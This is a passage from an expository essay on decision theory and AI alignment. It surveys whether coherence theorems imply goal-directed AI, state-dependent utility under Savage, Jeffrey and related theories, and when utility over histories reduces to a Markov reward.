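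The score has to be all or nothing. Suppose U instead awarded a point for each action that matched π, and π's first action switched the agent off. Following π would earn one point. Departing from π once and then matching it for the next ten steps would earn ten, so π would no longer be the best policy. In Shah's construction, a single departure permanently reduces the score to 0.

Shah's example is a robot that just twitches. Its behaviour maximises the utility function that gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to anything else. A robot that tried to twitch as much as possible would have a reason to collect spare parts and stop people from unplugging it, but Shah's robot does nothing to keep itself twitching. Few people would call it goal-directed, even though it maximises a utility function perfectly. The stamp collector who pays to go round in circles is also a perfect maximiser,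 since some utility function gives 1 to the histories in which she does so.

Shah thinks that people are likely to build goal-directed agents, and he doesn't claim that advanced AI systems will be like the twitching robot. But he argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't support the prediction that AI systems will be goal-directed. He sees the theorem as a way of describing choices compactly. With ten outcomes, a list of which one the agent picks from every pair has 45 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes contains the same information. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the agent satisfies the axioms, ten numbers are enough to describe all its choices among them. The axioms don't restrict which outcomes get the high numbers. Without chance, the theorem would amount to little more than transitivity, and Shah finds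 it hard to believe that anyone could show from transitivity alone that an AI system is dangerous.

### Snapshots and trajectories

Richard Ngo comes to a similar conclusion in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the coherence argument, in which strong enough optimisation removes any incoherence that people could predict. The axioms constrain only one ranking at a time, and Ngo adds that only one of the ranked outcomes can occur. Yudkowsky's argument is about what an agent does over time, so we have to decide what the outcomes are before we can apply the axioms to it.

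Outcomes could be snapshots of the world at an instant or trajectories, Ngo's term for entire histories of the world. Suppose an agent pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are snapshots, it has spent $150 to end up where it started, but if they are trajectories, it may value the round trip itself. Yudkowsky treats this behaviour as incoherent, so he must have something like snapshots in mind, but no coherence theorem requires utility to depend on snapshots instead of trajectories.

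Ngo also argues that snapshots are a poor fit for many ordinary goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. No snapshot shows whether she has succeeded, because by the end there may be no reliable record of who read it centuries before. Shah suggested a musician who wants to play a great song from start to finish and wouldn't be satisfied by playing the last note with a false memory of the rest.

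Even if we insist on snapshots, we can defend the traveller by saying that it doesn't return to quite the same state. It is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the journey. We could leave memory out of the description, but then an agent that visited a bad place to learn something useful and came back would also count as incoherent. People usually ignore small differences. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing the first offer. But the axioms don't require an agent to ignore such differences.

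Ngo concludes that we should stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour, and use the openly subjective idea of goal-directedness instead. He later added a note saying he was no longer confident that his two definitions were useful, although he stood by the broad argument. This doesn't weaken the objection much, because the objection requires only that no theorem settles what the outcomes are.

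### What the agent actually prefers

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that an observer can find a utility function for any behaviour. She replies that coherence can still matter without ruling any behaviour out, as long as it makes some behaviours more likely than others. It can do this because whether an agent is coherent depends on the preferences it actually has, which may be nothing like the observer's utility function.

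She imagines an assistant program that offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for evening access and can't attend the morning classes that the upgrade was for. An observer could suppose that the assistant likes agreeing to things, or prefers exactly this sequence of purchases. But if it only wants the user to have a gym membership, a better one if possible, and more money, and it weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, then it is wasting something it cares about and has a reason to change.

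Similarly, we could write down a utility function for the voucher holder in the tea-and-coffee example that gives the highest score to days on which the voucher is swapped twice. That function would match what the agent does but not what it wants, since the voucher holder always ranks such a day below doing nothing.

Grace expects agents that become more coherent to also become more goal-directed. If a creature will sometimes trade up to 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes no more than 10, she thinks it is more likely to settle on about 12 than to come to value one particular sequence of trades. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. After hundreds of thousands of years of human existence, people still violate the independence axiom in the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of decisions about lotteries.

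This reply works against the twitching robot, provided that the robot has preferences that its twitching frustrates. It is weaker against preferences that really depend on context. Grace agrees that it isn't incoherent for a creature to value a red ball at 15 blue balls on Tuesdays and at 10 on every other day, so the creature has no obvious reason of its own to change. Other people may have a reason to change it. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball and your AI system then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. Your preferences, rather than the system's, then give you a reason to remove its interest in Tuesdays.

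Yudkowsky has made a related reply based on training. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system for its results, so strategies that go round in circles score badly. He thinks training in almost any environment would eliminate a preference for circular histories. Others in the discussion answered that this adds the premise that AI systems will care about outcomes because developers train them to, and that the coherence argument applies only if this is true. The premise is plausible for systems trained to complete long tasks, but it needs its own evidence about what training produces.

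One participant illustrated the gap with a class of teenagers running a pretend stock market. The teenagers don't care about ending up with much play money, and trade only to move prices to their favourite numbers, so anyone who wanted the money could easily take it from them. Another participant replied that the teenagers would soon run out of money, and that people who traded coherently would then set the prices. That is a good reason to expect coherent prices, but it doesn't show that the teenagers came to want the money.

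### The best prediction

Ronny Fernandez tries to connect utility and goals through prediction. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, he agrees with Shah that every object maximises some utility function, but says that what matters is whether thinking of the object in that way is the best way to predict it. We could predict a chess program by working through its code on paper, but it is far quicker to ask what we would do in its position if we wanted to win. Thinking of a bottle cap as wanting something does not help us predict it.

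He also gives a version that doesn't depend on how much time the observer has, based on the shortest computer program that predicts a system's behaviour. For the twitching robot, that program might print "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the world, worked out the consequences of each possible movement, and picked the one with the highest utility would be much longer and no more accurate, so the robot doesn't count as goal-directed. For a system that achieves the same result by different means in many different situations, the program with a goal in it might be shorter. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, but only up to an additive constant.

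Shah objected that many people without technical training can best predict their laptops by imagining that the laptops want something, yet this is no reason to fear that laptops will take over. The objection works against the version that depends on the observer, but not against the shortest-program version, in which the owner's understanding doesn't affect whether the laptop is goal-directed. The shortest-program version has a practical weakness, however. To find out whether a proposed AI design is best predicted as a maximiser, we would have to work out how it would behave, and by then we could probably tell directly whether it would do anything dangerous.

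A simpler proposal is to rule out complicated utility functions. This excludes most of the functions that Shah's method produces, because the definition of U contains π. In general, we can't describe U more briefly than π, and anyone who knows π already knows what the agent will do. But a simple utility function can still score trajectories rather than snapshots. "Score 1 if someone reads the book every year for a thousand years" is a short description of a history. So is "score 1 if every action is a twitch", which is why Fernandez has to compare entire predictive programs, including the parts that model the world and make plans. The axioms don't require an agent's utility function to be simple, so we have to justify a preference for simple ones with evidence about the agents we expect to meet.

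### What the agent would have done

Shah's argument is more persuasive when we see an agent act only once. If we watch someone make a single trip around the San Francisco Bay, we learn little about whether they wanted the trip or made a series of mistakes. Shah accepts that the claim that an agent maximises expected utility isn't empty if we also know what the agent would have done in other situations.

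We can often find this out for software. Suppose we restore a trading program to the same starting state three times and offer it a different pair of stamps each time. It picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. The program has no memory of the earlier runs, so we can't explain the cycle by saying that they changed what it was choosing between.

The runs still differ in what the agent is offered. An offer is an observation and therefore part of the history, so U(h) can give stamp A a high score when the alternative is B and a low one when it is C. Shah's policy π already specifies what the agent would do after every possible history, so even a complete list of its hypothetical choices would fit his construction. The three runs are evidence of incoherence only if we treat getting stamp A as the same outcome whatever the alternative was. Shah therefore still concludes, despite the concession,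 that coherence arguments don't imply that AI is dangerous without further assumptions, either about the structure of the world or about which utility functions are possible.

### When only the final state counts

In *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, Wentworth makes an assumption of this kind, that utility depends only on the final state, and shows that coherence then rules out some behaviour.

His main example is a game in which a player starts with a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it. On each turn, the player chooses one of four operations:

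- double the number if it is divisible by 5, and otherwise leave it alone
- add 2
- subtract 1
- halve the number if it is even, and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1.

An operation that would take the number below 0 or above 99 has no effect. Only the number at the end earns points. Let V(n, t) be the best score the player can still reach from number n at time t. At the end, V(n, 10) = U(n). Before then, the value of a number is the highest value among the numbers the player can reach on the next turn. From 23, the four operations lead to 23, 25, 22 and 70, so:

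V(23, 5) = max{V(23, 6), V(25, 6), V(22, 6), V(70, 6)}.

This is an example of a Bellman equation. There is one for every number and every time before the end, and U doesn't appear in any of them. A program playing this game might store its values in a table (a cache) to avoid recalculating them. We can check that table against the equations without knowing which final numbers the program is aiming for. If one of the equations fails, the stored values aren't the correct values for any utility function over final numbers.

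Wentworth then extends the idea to agents that don't store values. Suppose a policy has one turn, in which it can keep the food it has or swap it, and it would always swap a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza, or a pizza for a cookie. If it takes the option with the highest value and breaks ties at random, always swapping means that there are no ties. At time 2, a carrot must then be worth more than a cookie, a pizza more than a carrot, and a cookie more than a pizza, which is impossible. If the policy can break ties in a fixed way, the three foods must all have the same value. With enough cycles among enough things, the only utility function left gives every outcome the same value.

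This result depends on knowing what the policy would do from each of three starting points, since someone who watched it start with a cookie would see only one swap. It also depends on the assumption that only the final state counts. Suppose we let the agent earn utility along the way as well, and write u(t, x, a) for what it gets from taking action a in state x at time t. Take any table of values V, however strange, and set:

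u(t, x, a) = V(x, t) − V(x′, t + 1),

where x′ is the state that a leads to. Taking action a now earns u and leaves the agent with V(x′, t + 1), and these add up to V(x, t). Every Bellman equation therefore holds, and the table is coherent whatever numbers we put in it. In the food example, it is enough to award one point for each swap. The circular policy then earns a point wherever it starts, and keeping the food earns nothing.

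Wentworth concludes that coherence constrains long-range planning, while even a rock's behaviour is compatible with short-term utility. His examples contain no chance events, and they don't cover agents that are only roughly coherent, although he expects similar results to hold for them. A commenter objected that there are many possibilities between a far-sighted planner and a rock. For example, someone might want to get out of debt eventually and also want to act honourably in the meantime.

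### How much context to allow

The person in debt cares about both the final state and the route to it. Coherence can still constrain this person if we know how much the route matters. Suppose the traveller's utility is the money it has at the end plus the dollar value of the journey. If the round trip costs $150 and we know no journey is worth more than $40 to this traveller, it would have done better to stay at home. If a journey could be worth $200 to it, the trip may have been worth the price. The more value we allow the route to have, the more an agent can spend on going in circles without counting as incoherent.

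| What utility can depend on | When a costly circular trip counts as incoherent | What this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The final state only | Whenever the agent values the money and could have stayed put | Goals such as playing a whole song, unless the final state records the performance |
| The final state, plus a limited value for the route | When the trip costs more than the route could be worth | Goals for which the route matters more than the limit allows |
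| The entire history | Never | Nothing |

Each row of the table allows more goals than the one above it and rules out less behaviour. Other restrictions lie between the last two rows, including axioms that limit how utility can depend on a history but still let the route matter. Predictions about whether AI systems will seek power depend heavily on which restriction we choose.

People often have good grounds for choosing one description of an outcome over another. We know enough about air travel to believe that someone who flies to Paris and back wanted to see Paris, and enough about ordinary shoppers to doubt that they enjoy paying more than they need to. In the discussion of *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, a reviewer complained that many readers of Shah's essay had come to greatly overestimate how hard it is to apply coherence arguments to real systems. That complaint is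 fair when we know what the agent cares about. With an unfamiliar AI system, we would first have to find out whether it distinguishes between outcomes that we would treat as the same, and we can't learn that from the axioms.

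## Utility that varies with the state of the world

A dollar may be worth more to an agent when it rains, perhaps because the agent will need a taxi. If we describe a dollar in the rain and a dollar in dry weather as different outcomes, one fixed ranking covers both. If the agent also knows the chance of rain, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives each outcome a utility. But in most decisions nobody states the probabilities. An observer then has to infer from the agent's choices both how likely it thinks rain is and how much it values money in the rain, and the choices don't contain enough information to determine both.

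### States, consequences and acts

Leonard Savage set out the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty in 1954. A state is a way the world might be that the agent can't control. A consequence is something that might happen to the agent. An act is a function f that assigns a consequence f(s) to every state s. In Savage's example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

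| Act | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, and five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, and a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, and a good egg lost | Five-egg omelette |

Savage proved that if an agent's ranking of acts satisfies his axioms, there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that the agent prefers whichever act f has the higher value of Σ P(s)·u(f(s)), summed over the states s. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived them from preferences between bets. If an agent would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if the home team wins, Savage infers that it considers rain more likely than a home win.

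That inference is sound only if $100 is worth the same to the agent in both events. Savage's formula assumes this, because u depends on the consequence and not on the state.

The theory also relies on constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. They let us compare two prizes without uncertainty about which state will occur. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that Savage assumes a constant act for every consequence, although this isn't among his axioms. In the omelette example, the constant act for a good six-egg omelette would have to produce one even when the sixth egg is rotten.

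Savage knew that the value of a prize can depend on the state. He imagined someone choosing between a bathing suit and a tennis racquet for a picnic that might be held near water or near a tennis court. The bathing suit is worth more near water, so he said that the consequences should be experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends. But a constant act, which has the same consequence in every state, would then have to provide the swim at a picnic with no water nearby. If we describe prizes finely enough that their value doesn't vary with the state, some of them can't occur in every state.

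### One set of bets, two sets of beliefs

Suppose an agent is indifferent between receiving a sum of money if it rains and receiving the same sum if it stays dry, for any sum of $1 or more. The obvious reading is that it gives rain a probability of 1/2 and values dollars equally in both states. But it could also give rain a probability of 1/3 and value a dollar twice as much in the rain. A dollar paid if it rains then contributes 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 to expected utility, and a dollar paid if it stays dry contributes 2/3 × 1 = 2/3, so the agent is still indifferent.

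The two readings agree about every other bet too. For simplicity, let utility be proportional to money within each state.

| Bet | Expected utility if rain has probability 1/2 and dollars are worth the same | Expected utility if rain has probability 1/3 and dollars are worth double in rain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 if it rains | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $1 if it is dry | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $3 if it rains | 3/2 | 2 |
| $2 whatever the weather | 2 | 8/3 |
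| $5 if it is dry | 5/2 | 10/3 |

Every number in the last column is 4/3 of the one beside it, so both columns give the same order. Probabilities other than 1/3 can also produce this order, for example if the agent gives rain a probability of 1 per cent and values a dollar 99 times as much in the rain.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general construction. If probabilities p(s) and a utility function u(x) fit the agent's choices, then so do any other probabilities q(s) that are nonzero wherever p(s) is, paired with the state-dependent utility u(s, x) = [p(s)/q(s)]·u(x). Every act keeps its expected utility because q(s)·u(s, x) = p(s)·u(x) in every state, so the agent's choices reveal only the product of probability and utility.

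Watching how the agent responds to new evidence doesn't distinguish the two readings either. Suppose the agent sees dark clouds, which it considers three times as likely before rain as before a dry day. On the first reading, its odds on rain go from 1:1 to 3:1, so a dollar paid if it rains becomes worth three times as much to it as a dollar paid if it stays dry. On the second, its odds go from 1:2 to 3:2, and a dollar is worth twice as much to it in the rain, so the ratio is again three to one.

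Simplicity is not enough reason to prefer the reading on which money has a constant value, because that reading can give different probabilities for different currencies. A 1990 paper by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane gives an example. Suppose a euro will be worth $1 if party A wins an election and $2 if party B wins. An agent is indifferent between any sum in dollars on A and the same sum in dollars on B. An observer who assumes that dollars have a constant value infers that each party has a probability of 1/2. But the same agent must be indifferent between €2 on A and €1 on B, since both pay $2. An observer who assumes that euros have a constant value infers that A has a probability of 1/3. Both observers have applied Savage's method correctly to the same agent and differ only in their choice of currency.

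This doesn't change the coherence argument's conclusion. The agent still maximises expected utility, its ranking of bets is fixed, and a dealer can't exploit it merely because it values money more in the rain. Either reading is enough to predict the agent's bets, but someone who wants to know what the agent believes, for example to use its forecasts, needs to know which one is right.

### What Savage's axioms exclude

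Savage's axioms rule out some kinds of state-dependent utility. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, illustrates this with a case that Robert Aumann raised in letters to Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Smith is a surgeon, and she wants to know what he thinks her chances are, so a decision theorist offers him bets on the outcome.

Suppose Mr. Smith would be more cautious about money if his wife died, so that his utility for x dollars is x if she lives and √x if she dies. He gives her death a probability of 1/2 and a quick recovery a probability of 1/10. With a $100 prize, betting on the quick recovery is worth 1/10 × 100 = 10 to him and betting on her death is worth 1/2 × √100 = 5. With a $9 prize, the values are 0.9 and 1.5. Judging by his bets, he appears to think the quick recovery is likelier than her death when the prize is large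 and less likely when it is small. One of Savage's axioms forbids this by requiring that an agent's choice of which event to bet on not depend on the size of the prize.

Or suppose he would give up worldly things if she died, so that his utility for x dollars would be −x. He would then rather bet on something impossible, and win nothing, than bet on her death and win money he wouldn't want. His bets would suggest that he thinks an impossible event is more likely than her death. Another axiom excludes this case by requiring the agent to rank prizes the same way in every state it considers possible.

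Baccelli argues that the first of these axioms is needed for the measurement to work but isn't a requirement of rationality. That seems right, since it isn't irrational to become more careful with money after a bereavement. Economists who study insurance routinely assume that the value of money depends on a person's health. The agent in the rain example satisfies both axioms on either reading. Its ranking of prizes and its attitude to risk are the same in every state, even if the scale of its utility isn't, so we can't use the axioms to tell which reading is correct.

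### Asking about hypothetical chances

One way to separate belief from value is to also ask what the agent would prefer if the states had some hypothetical probabilities. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, use these hypothetical preferences and require the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with them. In the rain example, we could ask the agent to suppose that rain has a probability of 1/2. If it would then prefer a bet that pays a dollar if it rains to one that pays a dollar if it stays dry, dollars are worth more to it in the rain. Since it is actually indifferent between the two bets, it must think rain is less likely than not.

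According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), this system doesn't guarantee unique beliefs, because the analyst chooses the hypothetical probabilities arbitrarily. A related system by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler does better. In the version in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the agent has one preference relation over ordinary acts and another over lotteries whose outcomes combine a state with a prize. Both relations satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and must agree within each state.

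To see how the extra ranking helps, let r be a stipulated chance of rain, and ask the agent to compare two lotteries. One gives "rain and $1" with probability r and "dry and nothing" otherwise. The other gives "rain and nothing" with probability r and "dry and $1" otherwise. The chance of rain is the same in both, so any liking for dry weather cancels out. If the agent is indifferent when r = 1/3, an extra dollar must be worth twice as much to it in the rain as in dry weather. We already know it is indifferent between the corresponding real bets, so its actual probability of rain must also be 1/3.

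Nobody can sell a lottery in which the weather is one of the prizes, so the agent can only report what it would prefer. Baccelli concluded in 2015 that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. This is awkward for economists who treat a preference as a summary of what someone chooses. Anyone willing to accept the agent's sincere answers has less difficulty, but might instead ask it directly how likely it thinks rain is.

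### Letting the agent influence the state

In 1961, the economist Jacques Drèze proposed an alternative that uses only choices. It drops the assumption that the agent can't affect which state occurs. Economists use the term moral hazard for cases where the agent can, such as when an insured homeowner becomes careless about fire.

*Moral Hazard, the Savage Framework, and State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) describes a manager who can recommend for or against promoting a colleague's employee, and so move the chance of promotion anywhere between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose she doesn't mind making either recommendation and her utility is the number of dollars she gets. If she holds a bet that pays $100 when the employee is promoted, she pushes the chance up to 3/4, so the bet is worth $75 to her. If the bet instead pays $100 when the employee isn't promoted, she pushes the chance down to 1/4,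 and the bet is again worth $75.

We could instead interpret her as someone to whom a dollar is worth twice as much if the promotion happens. To fit her valuation of bets that favour promotion, we have to lower her highest chance of promotion from 3/4 to 3/5, since doubling the value of money turns odds of 3:2 into weights of 3:1. To keep the weights of 1:3 when she pushes against promotion, we have to lower her lowest chance from 1/4 to 1/7. A certain $100 then has an expected utility of 160, because she can push for promotion while she waits for the money. A bet that pays $100 if there is no promotion has an expected utility of 6/7 × 100, or about 86. This interpretation therefore predicts that she would accept about $54 for certain in exchange for the bet, but the real manager wants $75, so we can reject it.

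Baccelli proves a general version. If the agent's bets lead it to bring about as many linearly independent probability distributions as there are states, no alternative state-dependent utility fits its choices. The proof assumes that the agent finds no way of exerting influence more burdensome than another, and that a state's effect on utility doesn't depend on which bet the agent holds. Baccelli also denies that influence is enough in general. Drèze's own analysis uses bets whose prizes are lotteries with stated probabilities, and a later approach by Karni requires an observer to see the actions through which the agent exerts influence.

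An agent's choices can sometimes reveal its probabilities even when it has no influence over the state. For example, a forecaster who can't affect the weather might have several estimates of the chance of rain, from 1/4 to 3/4, and rate each bet by its lowest expected utility. A bet that pays $100 if it rains is then worth $25 to her, and so is one that pays $100 if it stays dry. The probability she applies changes with the bet, as the manager's does, and Baccelli shows that under the same assumptions her choices can reveal her whole range of estimates. That range may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as her beliefs. This method doesn't work for an agent who has a single estimate of the weather, can't influence it, and maximises expected utility, so the agent that best fits the coherence argument is also the one whose beliefs are hardest to infer from its choices.

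### Doing without impossible acts

Gaifman and Liu address the other weakness in Savage's theory, its reliance on implausible constant acts. They show that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent isn't indifferent between them and each act under consideration has finitely many possible consequences.

Suppose the constant acts are receiving $20 and receiving nothing, with utilities of 1 and 0, and the cook's preferences among bets between them imply a probability of 0.8 that the sixth egg is good. We then look for an event E for which the cook is indifferent between "a six-egg omelette if the egg is good, and nothing if it is rotten" and "$20 if E happens, and nothing otherwise". If E has a probability of 0.6, the utility of a six-egg omelette when the egg is good is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. In general, Gaifman and Liu write u(P, x) for the utility of consequence x in a set of states P,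 and find it by dividing the utility of "x in P, and nothing elsewhere" by the probability of P. This method doesn't require the cook to imagine a six-egg omelette in a world where the sixth egg is rotten.

We could instead replace every consequence with a sum of money, which can be paid in any state. Gaifman and Liu reject this because much of the appeal of Savage's theory is that it can evaluate things other than money.

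The method allows utilities to depend on the state, but it doesn't identify what the agent in the rain example believes. If we take $1 and nothing as the two constant acts, it gives rain a probability of 1/2. The value of an umbrella may then vary with the weather, but the value of a dollar can't, because dollars are the unit of measurement. The method requires only two prizes, rather than all of them, to have a constant value, but the probabilities still depend on which two we choose.

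### When the agent thinks of something new

All of these theories give the agent a fixed list of states and outcomes, but *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) lets the list change. A planner choosing a site for a nuclear power station might never have thought of a tsunami, or might have thought of one without distinguishing the directions it could come from. In Dietrich's theory, a context fixes what the agent can conceive or is currently considering, and the agent has a separate set of states, set of outcomes, probability function and utility function in each context.

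This is a contextual utility function U(x; c) with rules that connect the contexts. Six axioms imply that a change of awareness affects the agent's numbers in the following ways:

- Utilities of outcomes that the change doesn't affect undergo a positive affine transformation.
- Probabilities of unaffected events keep their proportions to one another.
- Enough probabilities never change at all, and these play the part of objective risks.

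Suppose the planner gives a storm a probability of 0.2 and calm weather 0.8, then thinks of a tsunami and gives it 0.1. The other two become 0.18 and 0.72, which are still in the ratio 1:4. Similarly, if a minor power cut was 60 per cent of the way from a disaster to normal service on the planner's utility scale, it stays there, provided all three remain the same outcomes in the planner's mind. Dietrich shows that we can't generally choose the scales so that the utilities never need revising. If awareness never changes, the theory reduces to Savage's.

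These rules allow less change than U(x; c) does by itself. The person whose ranking of careers reversed after some e-mails about educational games broke the rule for utilities if "writer" and "game designer" meant the same to that person before and after. If the e-mails split "game designer" into several kinds of work the person had never imagined, the old outcome no longer exists and the rule permits a new ranking. To tell which happened, we need to know what the person had in mind. Dietrich allows an observer to infer this from how the problem was framed or from the agent's reports or choices, but the theorem takes the answer as given.

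### Valuing propositions

Richard Jeffrey's theory, which he published in 1965 and Ethan Bolker developed mathematically, drops the division into states, consequences and acts. The agent has a probability and a utility for every proposition it can consider, including "it will rain", "I will get a dollar" and "I will take the umbrella". If X and Y can't both be true, the utility of "X or Y" is the average of their utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

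U(X or Y) = [P(X)·U(X) + P(Y)·U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)]

State-dependence then needs no special treatment. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 2 to "a dollar and rain" and 1 to "a dollar and dry weather", and would learn nothing about the weather from getting the dollar. If rain has a probability of 1/3, the utility of "I get a dollar" is 1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × 1 = 4/3. If a forecast raises the probability to 2/3, the utility rises to 5/3. The forecast changes the utility of getting a dollar without changing the utility of a dollar in the rain or a dollar in dry weather.

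Jeffrey's theory doesn't need constant acts either. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025) objects that Savage's theory requires an agent to rank every function from states to consequences, including one in which a coin toss decides whether there is a nuclear attack. An agent in Jeffrey's theory can leave out anything it considers impossible. It can also assign probabilities to its own acts, which Savage's agent can't do.

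But Jeffrey's theory doesn't generally identify beliefs. Bolker's theorem fixes probability and utility only up to a transformation that can change both. Suppose dry weather and rain each have a probability of 1/2, with utilities of 1 and −1, so "dry or rain" has a utility of 0. We could instead give dry weather a probability of 3/4 and a utility of 2/3, and rain a probability of 1/4 and a utility of −2. The average is still 0, and the three propositions keep their order.

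Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, uses Jeffrey's theory in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) to question whether a rational agent needs a utility function over complete worlds. Demski argues against the view that utility is a computable function of the complete physical state of the universe. Such a function receives only facts about particles or fields, so it has to include a way to detect everything the agent cares about, such as beauty or consciousness. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can value propositions about people and tables directly, without evaluating a whole world.

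Demski illustrates what computability excludes with an agent that gets 10 if it ever presses a certain button and −10 if it never does. To compute the utility of a whole history, a program would have to search for the day the agent presses the button. If the agent never presses it, the search never ends. But the agent can work out its expected utility without evaluating the whole history. If it gives itself a 90 per cent chance of eventually pressing the button, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If it keeps putting this off and the chance falls to 60 per cent, its expected utility falls to 2.

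A reviewer of the post objected that these expectations can be uncomputable too. Suppose something runs a randomly chosen computer program and presses the button if and only if the program halts. We can simulate this process for as long as we like, but no algorithm can compute the probability that the button is ever pressed. Valuing propositions therefore helps only with some beliefs about the future. The reviewer also doubted that anyone needs preferences of this kind. Demski allowed them so as not to rule out preferences that people might really have.

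They also disagreed about whether an agent's concepts need to be fixed. The reviewer thought that an agent could keep a utility function over the ordinary things it cares about, such as people, and later learn how physics affects them. On this view, new physics changes only the agent's beliefs about those things. Demski replied that people move between ways of describing the world when they judge value, such as those of an economist and a hippie, and that working out how to combine them may never end. If so, there may be no final list of outcomes for a utility function to score, even though the agent can keep its valuations consistent as it goes along.

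## Utility over whole histories, and when it reduces to a reward at each step

How much an agent values a cup of coffee may depend on how many cups it has already drunk. A single utility function can account for this if it scores whole histories, but such functions can fit any behaviour. They are also awkward to use, because the value of the agent's latest step can depend on everything that came before it. In reinforcement learning, developers usually prefer a Markov reward, a number that depends only on the latest step. Several theorems state the conditions preferences must meet for a utility over histories to reduce to a Markov reward. When preferences don't meet these conditions, adding a little memory sometimes makes the reduction possible.

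### From histories to rewards

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues set out to determine exactly when it holds. They apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms to lotteries over finite histories, which gives each history h a utility u(h).

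Let t be a single step, made up of one observation and one action, and let h·t be the history h followed by t. We can then define the reward for t as the amount by which it raises utility:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

If the agent takes step a and then step b, these rewards are u(a) − u(ε) and u(a·b) − u(a), where ε is the empty history. They add up to u(a·b) − u(ε). Since u(ε) is a constant, an agent that maximises expected total reward also maximises expected utility.

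So the reward hypothesis follows from the four axioms alone, provided that the reward may depend on h. But such a reward can be hard to compute. Suppose a robot's goal is to visit every room in a building. Entering the kitchen deserves a reward only if the robot hasn't been there before, so whoever computes the reward needs a record of every room visited. In general, computing the reward requires a perfect memory of the history, which the agent, or a person supervising it, may not be able to keep.

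### The fifth axiom

To get rid of h, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference, which uses choices between lotteries to express strength of preference. Suppose an agent prefers A to B α times as strongly as it prefers C to D. Then u(A) − u(B) = α[u(C) − u(D)], so u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C). Dividing by 1 + α turns each side into the expected utility of a lottery. The agent must therefore be indifferent between a lottery that gives A with probability 1/(1 + α) and D otherwise, and one that gives B with probability 1/(1 + α) and C otherwise.

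The axiom applies this to futures that begin with the same step. For every step t there must be a number γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that for all lotteries A and B over histories:

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

This amounts to u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]. Putting t in front of two futures can shrink or erase the difference in their utilities, but can't enlarge or reverse it. The factor γ(t) may depend on t but not on the futures that follow.

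If γ(t) = 1, the agent is indifferent between two coin tosses. The first gives t followed by A on heads, or just B on tails. The second gives t followed by B on heads, or just A on tails. The agent goes through t with the same probability either way, and doesn't mind which future t delays, even if it much prefers one of them.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r(t) such that, with u(ε) = 0,

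u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

For a history of three steps this gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is 0.9 for every step, the third reward is multiplied by 0.81. If γ is always 1, the agent adds up its rewards. If γ is 0 at some step, rewards after that step don't count, as when a game ends. The agent's preferences determine γ, so the designer can't choose it for convenience.

The preferences determine r up to multiplication by a positive number, but we can't add a constant to r as we can to a utility function. Suppose γ is 1 and the agent can choose either a single step worth 3 or two steps worth 1 each. The totals are 3 and 2, so it prefers the single step. If we add 2 to every reward, the totals become 5 and 6, and it prefers the two steps.

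The theorem covers environments in which the next observation depends on the whole history, because the goals it describes are defined without reference to the environment. To connect goals to behaviour, Bowling and colleagues assume that the agent compares policies only by the histories they produce. The agent weakly prefers one policy to another if, for every history length beyond some point, it weakly prefers the first policy's lottery over histories of that length. On this assumption, an agent can't care what it would have done in a situation that never arises.

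### The second cup

A taste for one cup of coffee is enough to break the fifth axiom. Suppose a first coffee is worth 5 to an agent and a second is worth −1, so that u(coffee) = 5 and u(coffee, coffee) = 4. If these preferences had a Markov reward, r(coffee) would be 5, and the formula would give

4 = 5 + γ(coffee) × 5,

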